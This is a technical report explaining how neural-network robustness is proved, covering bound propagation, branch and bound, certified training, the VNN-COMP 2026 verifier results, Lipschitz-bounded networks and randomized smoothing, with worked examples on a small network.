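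That network recognises activities such as walking and standing from 561 measurements taken by wearable sensors. For changes of up to 1/200 of each measurement's range, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property at a 90% threshold in 11 seconds and found a counterexample at 60%. It could not settle the asymmetric property at 90% within two hours. For a smaller network that classifies particles at CERN, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property at 80% in 58 seconds but ran out of time at 70%. Both networks are small, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen observe that local verifiers can handle larger networks than global ones can.

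A property that depends on confidence can also hold trivially. In the small network, B's score never exceeds A's by more than 1, so confidence in B never rises above 73%. With a threshold of 75%, the symmetric property holds for every ε because the system never answers B. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this risk and looked for inputs at which each of their networks exceeded the threshold. They found such inputs for every network except one, which gives collision-avoidance advice to aircraft.

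## Proving a guarantee by bounding a trained network's outputs

Local verifiers can handle larger networks than global ones because they bound the outputs over one small input set at a time. Even a loose bound can prove a guarantee, so a verifier can start with one that is quick to compute and use more computation only if that bound is inconclusive.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method gives every number in the network a range and carries the ranges forward one layer at a time. If the values entering a layer lie within r of a centre c, its weighted sums lie within r′ of a new centre c′:

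$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here |W| is the table of weights with every minus sign removed. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range separately, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

In the small network at (2, 1), the first hidden unit, h₁, lies between 3 − 2ε and 3 + 2ε, and the second, h₂, lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε, as long as ε is below 0.5. Adding and subtracting these ranges gives

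$$4 - 4\varepsilon \le z_A \le 4 + 4\varepsilon, \qquad 3 - 4\varepsilon \le z_B \le 3 + 4\varepsilon$$

The lowest value for A exceeds the highest value for B only when ε is below 0.125, half the true limit of 0.25. At ε = 0.2, the intervals give a lowest margin of −0.6, but the true lowest margin is 0.2.

The method loses precision because it treats the two hidden units as independent. The lower limit for A's score combines the lowest h₁ with the lowest h₂. But h₁ is lowest when the second input falls, and h₂ is lowest when the second input rises, so no single input produces both.

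A verifier can avoid the loss in this case by subtracting the scores before bounding them. The h₁ terms cancel and the margin becomes 2h₂ − 1, so the verifier can use the range of h₂ to prove class A for every ε below 0.25. This helps only in the last layer. Earlier layers lose precision in the same way, and the losses multiply. If each unit in a layer has 100 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, the layer makes the ranges ten times wider. After three such layers, an input change of ±0.01 becomes a range of ±10, unless a ReLU clips it.

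### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation tracks how each number depends on the inputs. If a ReLU cannot switch between zero and a positive value inside the input set, its output is either zero or a weighted sum, and the method loses no precision. Both units in the small network are stable in this sense when ε is below 0.5. The method therefore recovers the formulas 2x₁ and 2x₂ + 1 for the two scores, which give the exact limit of 0.25.

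A ReLU that can switch is unstable. No single weighted sum describes its output, but two straight lines can enclose it. If the sum s entering the unit ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

$$\alpha s \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(s) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, works backward from the output, replacing each unstable ReLU with one of these lines until the bound depends only on the inputs.

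For example, let ε be 1, so that the first input runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. Their sum stays between 1 and 5, so h₁ is stable. Their difference runs from −1 to 3, so h₂ is unstable, and its upper line is 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1). Therefore

$$z_A = h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; (x_1 + x_2) + 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2 + 1) \;=\; 1.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.75$$

The right side is largest at (3, 2), where it equals 6.5. Interval propagation gives 8 because it adds the highest h₁ (5) to the highest h₂ (3). The true maximum is 6.

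The best slope for the lower line depends on which quantity the verifier is bounding. For A's score, a slope of 1 gives the exact minimum of 2, while a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of only 1. For the margin, a slope of 0 gives the exact minimum of −1, while a slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −3. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound as far as it can.

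Some other verifiers, including PyRAT and CORA, track dependence with zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If the inputs are 2 + e₁ and 1 + e₂, the stable hidden units are 3 + e₁ + e₂ and 1 + e₁ − e₂. Adding them cancels e₂ and gives 4 + 2e₁ for A's score.

### Branch and bound

Suppose an engineer needs A's score to stay within 2.2 of its reference value, 4, when ε is 1, so it must stay between 1.8 and 6.2. The guarantee is true, because the score stays between 2 and 6. Linear relaxation proves the lower limit but allows values up to 6.5, so it can't show whether the guarantee holds.

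Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases at an unstable ReLU, here h₂. If the first input is at least as large as the second, h₂ equals their difference, and A's score is 2x₁, which is at most 6. If the first input is smaller, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 5 anywhere in the box. These cases cover every input, so the score never exceeds 6 and the guarantee holds.

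| Method | Class A proved for ε below | Upper bound on zA at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, each score separately | 0.125 | 8 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 0.25 | 6 |
| True value | 0.25 | 6 |

The bound of 5 in the second case is looser than necessary because it comes from the input (3, 2), which that case excludes. The second case requires x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0, so adding β(x₂ − x₁) for any positive β still gives a valid upper bound. With β = 1, the bound becomes 2x₂, which is at most 4. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to multipliers of this kind. They build each case's condition into the bound, which can reduce the number of further splits needed in a large network.

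A verifier can also split the inputs. Splitting the first input's range at 2 makes h₂ stable in the upper half, where the bound is 6, and reduces the bound in the lower half to about 4.7. PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for large ones. Splitting inputs works well for a controller with five inputs but badly for a network that processes photographs and has thousands of inputs.

With many unstable ReLUs, the verifier keeps splitting cases, dropping each one as soon as the bound proves the property there. If it had to split every case for 20 rounds, it would end up with about a million cases, so tight bounds matter mainly because they stop this growth early. If a case yields an input that violates the property, the verifier reports that input as a counterexample. Once a case fixes the state of every ReLU, a solver can answer the remaining linear problem exactly, which makes the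 method complete.

### Exact encodings

Early complete verifiers expressed the whole question as conditions for a solver. Katz and colleagues used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which a solver searches for values that satisfy a logical combination of conditions. The conditions describe a counterexample, in which the input lies in the input set, each unit's output matches its formula, and another class scores at least as high as the original one. Their program let a ReLU's formula fail temporarily while it repaired the other conditions, and split a ReLU into two cases only when repairs did not work.

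NeuralSAT, a newer program of this kind, records each combination of ReLU states that leads to a contradiction and skips every later case that contains that combination.

Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which optimises a quantity under linear conditions when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with incoming sum s and output h, the conditions are

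$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge s, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le s - l\,(1-a)$$

These conditions force h to equal s when a is 1 and zero when a is 0. The solver can then minimise the margin exactly.

The two approaches are closely related. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions together limit h to at most u(s − l)/(u − l), which is CROWN's upper line. A mixed-integer solver starts from this relaxation and uses branching to make each a either 0 or 1. The approaches differ mostly in speed. Bound propagation consists of large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly, so it can handle many cases at once. α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks and supplies it with tight bounds on each unit.

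### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input in a given set makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network once, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

A construction like theirs shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. This is a standard NP-complete problem. Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, and "not r" by 1 − r. A single ReLU then computes whether a clause holds:

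$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - p - q - (1-r)\big)$$

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. Another ReLU gives a penalty, p − ReLU(2p − 1), that is zero only when p is 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of the clause values minus all the penalties. For a formula with 50 clauses, the output can reach 50 only if some choice satisfies every clause. A verifier that could quickly answer every question about such networks could therefore quickly solve every such formula, which most computer scientists doubt any program can do.

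The hardness result concerns the worst case over all networks and properties, so a particular network may be easier to verify. Trained image classifiers, for example, are not built to encode logic problems. The number of cases to check depends on how many ReLUs are unstable inside the input set, which may be a small fraction of the total. A network with a million ReLUs, ten of them unstable, has at most 2^10 = 1,024 cases.

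Sound but incomplete methods can still be fast even though exact verification is NP-complete. Interval propagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network, however hard the exact question is, but its bounds can be loose and it may answer "unknown". Unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. Engineers who want proofs therefore have a strong reason to change the network as well as the verifier.

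### Training networks that are easier to prove

Whereas adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, certified training reduces an upper bound. For each training image, it computes a lower bound on the winning class's lead over each rival, and then calculates the loss as if all these worst leads occurred together. The true worst case lies between the two:

$$L_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S} L(x') \;\le\; L_{\text{ver}}$$

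If the upper bound is small enough, the network provably gives that image the right label throughout the input set.

Lowering the upper bound changes the weights in ways that make the bound tighter. In the small network, h₁ adds the same amount to both scores, so it never affects the class. Removing it leaves scores of h₂ and 1 − h₂ and the same margin at every input, but computing a separate interval for each score now proves class A for every ε below 0.25 instead of 0.125. Certified training favors changes like this one. It also steers the network away from useful functions whose bounds are loose, which reduces ordinary accuracy.

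Gowal and colleagues introduced training with interval bounds in 2019, widening the input sets gradually from zero to keep training stable. Intervals are the loosest of the bounds described here, yet methods based on them currently give the best certified results, which Kaulen and colleagues find surprising. Two recent variants replace the upper bound with an estimate that may fall below the true worst-case loss. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the two losses above, and SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around a point that an attack has found. A low training loss therefore does not prove robustness, but the guarantee still holds because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

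*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives results for six classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timed out (%) | Highest possible robust accuracy (%) |
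|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

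At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the other network but may be more robust, because the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided. Across all six networks, the verifier timed out 2,994 times, using about 830 hours of computation without producing an answer.

Branching contributes much more at small perturbation limits than at large ones. In figures collected by Kaulen and colleagues, an earlier MTL-IBP network at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with bounds alone and 63.24% with a complete verifier. For its counterpart at 8/255, certified accuracy rose only from 34.64% to 35.44%. Kaulen and colleagues also found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 left their comparison of CIFAR-10 training methods unchanged, while the verification time for one method fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend designing networks that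 can be verified quickly instead of allowing ever longer runs.

Some reported progress in certified training has come from better tuning. Kaulen and colleagues gave four methods the same automated search for good training settings. At 2/255, the certified accuracy of an older method that combines intervals with CROWN rose from 53.97% to 59.86%, and its ordinary accuracy rose by 5 points. At 8/255, all four methods had similar results. Plain interval training had reached 34.97% at 8/255 in 2021, about half a point below the 2026 figure in the table.

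The published numbers are probably too high for new images, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using separate images, the networks were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255.

### Proved accuracy and accuracy under attack

Networks without proofs do much better in attack tests. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a very large network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. It correctly classified 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, it correctly classified 73.71% at the 8/255 limit. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the network first on the RobustBench leaderboard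 for CIFAR-10.

The best certified figure in the table for the same limit is 35.49%, 38 percentage points below Bartoldson and colleagues' result under attack. A stronger verifier would barely narrow the gap, because that network's robust accuracy would be only 36.83% even if every image left undecided by a timeout were robust. For at least 63% of the test images, the network either misclassifies the original or has an adversarial example within the limit. Even its accuracy on unaltered images, 57.19%, is lower than Bartoldson and colleagues' result under attack.

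Most of the gap therefore arises in training. At 8/255, keeping a network's interval bounds tight greatly reduces its accuracy. Differences in network size and training data account for an unknown part of the gap. The CIFAR-10 training set contains only 50,000 images, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 10,000 times as many samples. Nobody has shown how far certified training would improve with comparable resources.

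A better attack could lower the 73.71%, but no attack within the limit can bring the certified network below 35.49%. The unproved network is still likely to have the higher average accuracy under such attacks, because a new attack would have to cut its score by more than half to bring it down to 35.49%, and adversarial training has so far held up much better than that. The certified network is more useful when a system needs to know which individual answers are stable, but it misclassifies 43% of ordinary images. Requiring proof at this limit therefore makes the second premise of the safety argument, that the original answer is right, much harder to satisfy.

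Robustness may never reach 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from hundreds of training runs that robustness at 8/255 would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data and computation. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced processors.

They then showed three members of their own team the 2,629 altered images that fooled the network. On average, the three gave the original label for about 64% of them. If people would label all the other images correctly, human accuracy would be 90.46%. With some help from GPT-4, the team judged 727 images invalid because they now showed a different class or no longer showed anything clear. Leaving these out raised the network's score to 79.49%.

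Three colleagues are a small sample, and people also found some of the unaltered versions difficult. Still, the result suggests that the third premise, that the right answer stays the same, already fails for some CIFAR-10 images at the usual limit.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 benchmarks, and used 467 networks. Each team chose one of several rented computers that cost the same. The time limits on all the problems totaled 132 hours.

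The rules scale scores so that the best program in each benchmark gets 100, which stops large benchmarks from dominating the total. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems (93.8%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck solved 92.1%, PyRAT 79.4% and NeuralSAT 78.2%.

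Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark, which uses a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants). Both leading programs solved all 1,080 of its problems. Without those problems, the share solved falls to 90.9% for α,β-CROWN and 88.4% for Vibecheck. The table shows how much the results varied between benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
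|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 each | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |
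| Networks with certified training | – | 60 | 38 | 33 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16 but only 61.5% of those for the vision transformers, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 problems, however, allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose with straight lines than a ReLU is. For the traffic-sign networks, whose units mostly output only +1 or −1, the programs found counterexamples but proved no properties.

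These shares are not certified accuracies, because the designers chose the problems for their difficulty. They removed transformer problems that a strong attack or a simple relaxation could settle, and filtered the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems in a similar way. The benchmark of networks with certified training includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

ACT's result on the transformer benchmark needs caution. The program reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best reported 123. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal when a verifier reports false proofs, because they removed nearly all problems with counterexamples. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. If ACT's transformer proofs are wrong, α,β-CROWN should have received 100 points for that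 benchmark instead of 61.5.

A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough measure of what branching adds. It tries an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with adjusted slopes, and then stops without branching. It solved 46% of the main-track problems. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to the winner's 1,982. Some benchmarks leave out the problems that plain CROWN can solve, which exaggerates this difference.

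Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new entrant to the competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. NeuralSAT had taken second place in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, Vibecheck solved 471 more problems than NeuralSAT and more than twice as many as nnenum, an established verifier from Stony Brook. The organisers found no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, but this is weaker evidence of soundness than a proof.

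Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, including zonotopes, adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. AI coding agents can evidently make good verifiers much cheaper to build. Like α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck still failed on many of the hardest problems. Of the 60 problems on networks with certified training, it left 27 unsolved and α,β-CROWN left 22.

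## Networks designed to carry a guarantee

A verifier checks a network that has already been trained, and may spend minutes on one input without reaching an answer. Engineers can avoid this search by designing the network to provide a robustness radius with each prediction. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes, so a single run gives both the class and the radius. Randomized smoothing runs an ordinary network on many noisy copies of the input, chooses the most common class, and calculates the radius from that class's share of the predictions.

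### Lipschitz limits

A function F has a Lipschitz bound L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance that its input moves:

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. For a classifier, F(x) is the list of scores. Suppose class c leads by a margin m. The smallest change to the scores that lets a rival draw level lowers the winner's score by m/2 and raises the rival's by m/2, which is a change of ℓ2 length m/√2. Since the scores move at most L times as far as the input, the class cannot change until the input has moved at least

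$$r = \frac{m}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

In the small network used throughout the report, the first layer turns an input change (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). The squared length of the result is (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²), so the layer lengthens every change by a factor of exactly √2. The ReLU never lengthens a change. The second layer adds and subtracts in the same way and lengthens changes by another factor of √2, so L = √2 × √2 = 2. At (2, 1) the margin is 1, so the radius is 1/(2√2), or about 0.354, which equals the true distance to the boundary.

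The same L applies to every other input, but the computed radius is not always as close to the true distance. At (0, 3), class B leads by 1 and the formula again gives 0.354, but the true distance is 2.47. Around that point, the second hidden unit outputs zero and the margin is constant. Because a single L must be large enough for the steepest part of the function, the formula understates the radius wherever the function is flatter.

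For regression, the bound is itself the guarantee. If the input moves by at most ε, then

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le L\varepsilon$$

If score A is the output of interest, L is again 2, so any input change of ℓ2 size up to 0.15 changes the score by at most 0.3. The guarantee is global because it holds around every possible input.

The designer still has to choose L to suit the task. If the correct steering angle differs by 10 degrees between two inputs that are 0.5 apart, a network with L below 20 degrees per unit cannot be right at both. The bound can also be weak for large images. Changing each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph by 0.01 produces a total change of 3.9 in ℓ2 norm. If a network with L = 1 estimates distance in metres, its estimate could then change by up to 3.9 metres within the bound.

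### Large margins and unknown constants

A large margin means little unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. One is a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer design, and its margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other has L = 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance, even though this radius corresponds to a margin of 0.34, 30 times smaller than the ResNet's. Multiplying the scores by ten, as in the earlier example, also multiplies L by ten, so the radius stays the same.

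Most standard networks have some finite L (those with ordinary attention layers do not), but its value is unknown after training. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, which can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million, and the certified radius is about a millionth of what the true constant would give.

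### Orthogonal layers

The product overstates L because the layers stretch different directions by different amounts. An orthogonal layer avoids this by preserving the length of every change, as a rotation or reflection does. A stack of such layers has a constant of exactly 1, and the product is also 1. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 makes both layers of the small network orthogonal. If the constant term in the second layer is also halved, the scores halve and L falls from 2 to 1, so the radius at (2, 1) is still 0.354.

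Ordinary training would soon push the weights away from orthogonality. An early remedy added a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights become less orthogonal. Brau and colleagues note that this leaves the layers only nearly orthogonal, so the limit on L is not strict.

Most later designs calculate the weights from other numbers that training can change freely. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, training could adjust a single angle, and the layer would always be the rotation by that angle. For larger layers, one formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), the matrix exponential of any square table θ minus the same table flipped across its diagonal. The result is always an orthogonal table. The extra calculation slows training, but for ordinary layers engineers can do it once before the network goes into use and store the resulting weights.

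The activation function between layers also matters, because a ReLU shrinks many changes in its input and so reduces the margin. Designers therefore often prefer alternatives such as sorting the numbers in pairs or taking absolute values.

A limit on L rules out some functions, and a particular design might rule out more. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that one family of ReLU networks with L = 1 can approximate every single-output function with L = 1. With a single output, any unavoidable loss of accuracy therefore comes from the limit on L and not from the design. Nobody has proved the same for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

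### Training for margins

A network with L = 1 can still have margins close to zero, in which case its certificates are correct but useless. Training therefore has to reward margin as well as accuracy. The simplest suitable loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ L\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon - m\big)$$

where m is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The loss reaches zero when the network is right and its certificate covers ε. With L = 1, that takes a margin of 0.2 for a radius of 36/255 and 1.41 for a radius of 1. The network cannot get there by scaling up its scores, since L is fixed, so training has to move the boundary away from the images.

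Many researchers use a smoother loss that subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before comparing it with the others. Some versions set the offset based on the highest-scoring incorrect class, and others give less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target. Putting more emphasis on large certified radii during training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

### LipNeXt

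Lipschitz-bounded networks long remained small and did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters by reducing the computation needed to train the orthogonal layers. Each training step multiplies a layer's weights by a matrix very close to a rotation, so the weights stay almost exactly orthogonal. Because each step is small, the program can calculate this matrix from the first few terms of a series. Small errors still build up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces the weights with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

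Hu and colleagues also removed convolutions, which image networks use to replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. They prove that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, a convolution preserves all lengths only if it shifts the whole picture, with or without reversing the sign of every pixel value. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, split among four directions, and uses orthogonal layers to mix the channels. Without the shifts, its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

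The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, LiResNet and BRONet, on ImageNet. Figures are percentages, and each radius uses a separately trained network.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Ordinary accuracy, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
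| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The gain at radius 1 is large, but at 36/255 most of LipNeXt's advantage over BRONet disappears when BRONet also trains on artificially generated images. LipNeXt might benefit from such images too. A radius of 36/255 is very small for a photograph, since it covers a change of one brightness step to at most 1,296 of the image's 150,528 values.

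Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects certified accuracy at radius 1, using 400 of the ImageNet classes. Doubling the width of the network raised accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and a second doubling raised it to 30.0%. Accuracy was still rising with width at the largest size they tried, but each doubling roughly quadrupled the number of parameters. Making a network of medium width four times deeper added less than one point.

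On CIFAR-10, the amount of training data came to limit certified accuracy. Increasing a network from 64 million to 256 million parameters lowered the share of images certified at a perturbation radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With generated images added to the training data, a network of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and certified 81.7% of images at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Brau and colleagues report that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so continued gains would need rapidly growing amounts of data.

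### Randomized smoothing

The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the original network f gives most often to noisy copies of the input x:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each input number with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if class A wins with probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

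$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or 1.16.

With two classes, the proof uses the classifier that would lose votes fastest. An attacker who shifts the input also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the 1% of copies that vote against A lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, a distance of 1.16. After a shift of 1, the centre is still 0.33 standard deviations from the boundary on A's side, and A keeps 63% of the vote. A shift of 1.16 reduces A's share to 50%. Any other classifier that starts with 99% keeps at least as many votes after the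 same shift. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, because the actual classifier might have this flat boundary.

In the small network, whose boundary is a straight line, smoothing gives the true distance to the boundary. At (2, 1) with σ = 0.5, 76.0% of noisy copies receive class A and the radius is 0.354, again the true distance. At (0, 3), where the Lipschitz formula also gave 0.354, smoothing with σ = 1 gives the true distance, 2.47. The vote depends on where the boundary lies, not on how steep the scores are.

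The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, while the certified radius is usually below 2. Noise obscures large photographs less than small ones, because averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels cuts σ to a quarter and still leaves a recognisable picture if the original was big enough.

### Estimating the vote

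Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then run it on 100,000 fresh copies, count the votes for that class and calculate a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. They use fresh copies because a class that won the first count partly by luck would otherwise look stronger than it is. The program assigns all the remaining probability to one rival, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the lower limit on pA is not above 50%, the program abstains.

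Sampling puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose all n copies agree. If pA were below 0.001 to the power 1/n, the chance of such agreement would be below 0.1%, so this value is the highest lower limit that the program can claim. For n = 100,000 it is 0.99993, and

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/n}\big) \approx 3.8\,\sigma$$

The number of copies limits the guarantee, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The ceiling is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 4.35σ with a million, so each tenfold increase adds little more than 0.5σ.

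The simplified formula also understates the radius because it assigns all the remaining probability to one rival class. If class A has 60% of the vote and each of four rivals has 10%, the simplified formula gives 0.25σ and the full one gives 0.77σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recovers part of this difference, without extra runs of the network, by using confidence intervals that account for how many classes are really competing.

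A system that needs only the class can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction, was right 65% of the time and abstained on 12% of images. But an attacker can make such a system abstain without leaving the certified radius, because the certificate guarantees only that the ideal vote will have the same winner, not that a small sample will be enough to identify it. In the example with pA = 0.99, a shift of 1 may reduce class A's share of the vote to 63%. With 100 copies and the 99.9% confidence that Cohen and colleagues use, the system would then abstain about three times in four.

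### Noise, denoisers and ImageNet accuracy

The formula holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. Ordinary networks do not, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. They certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. As the radius grew from 0.5 to 3, the best σ rose from 0.25 to 1 and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 67% to 44%.

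Later systems put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, which here cleans each copy in one step. The denoiser and the classifier together count as f, so the proof still applies. A bad denoiser lowers the share of votes and the radius, but the certificate remains valid.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show how the denoiser loses accuracy. The denoiser estimates the noise and subtracts it, so the cleaned picture equals the original plus σ times the error in that estimate. When σ is large, the cleaned picture may no longer resemble those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for noise that misleads the denoiser and classifier together, and train the classifier on the resulting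 pictures.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) use one network, without a separate denoiser. They first train it to represent a picture in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, from almost clean to very noisy, and then train it to classify pictures.

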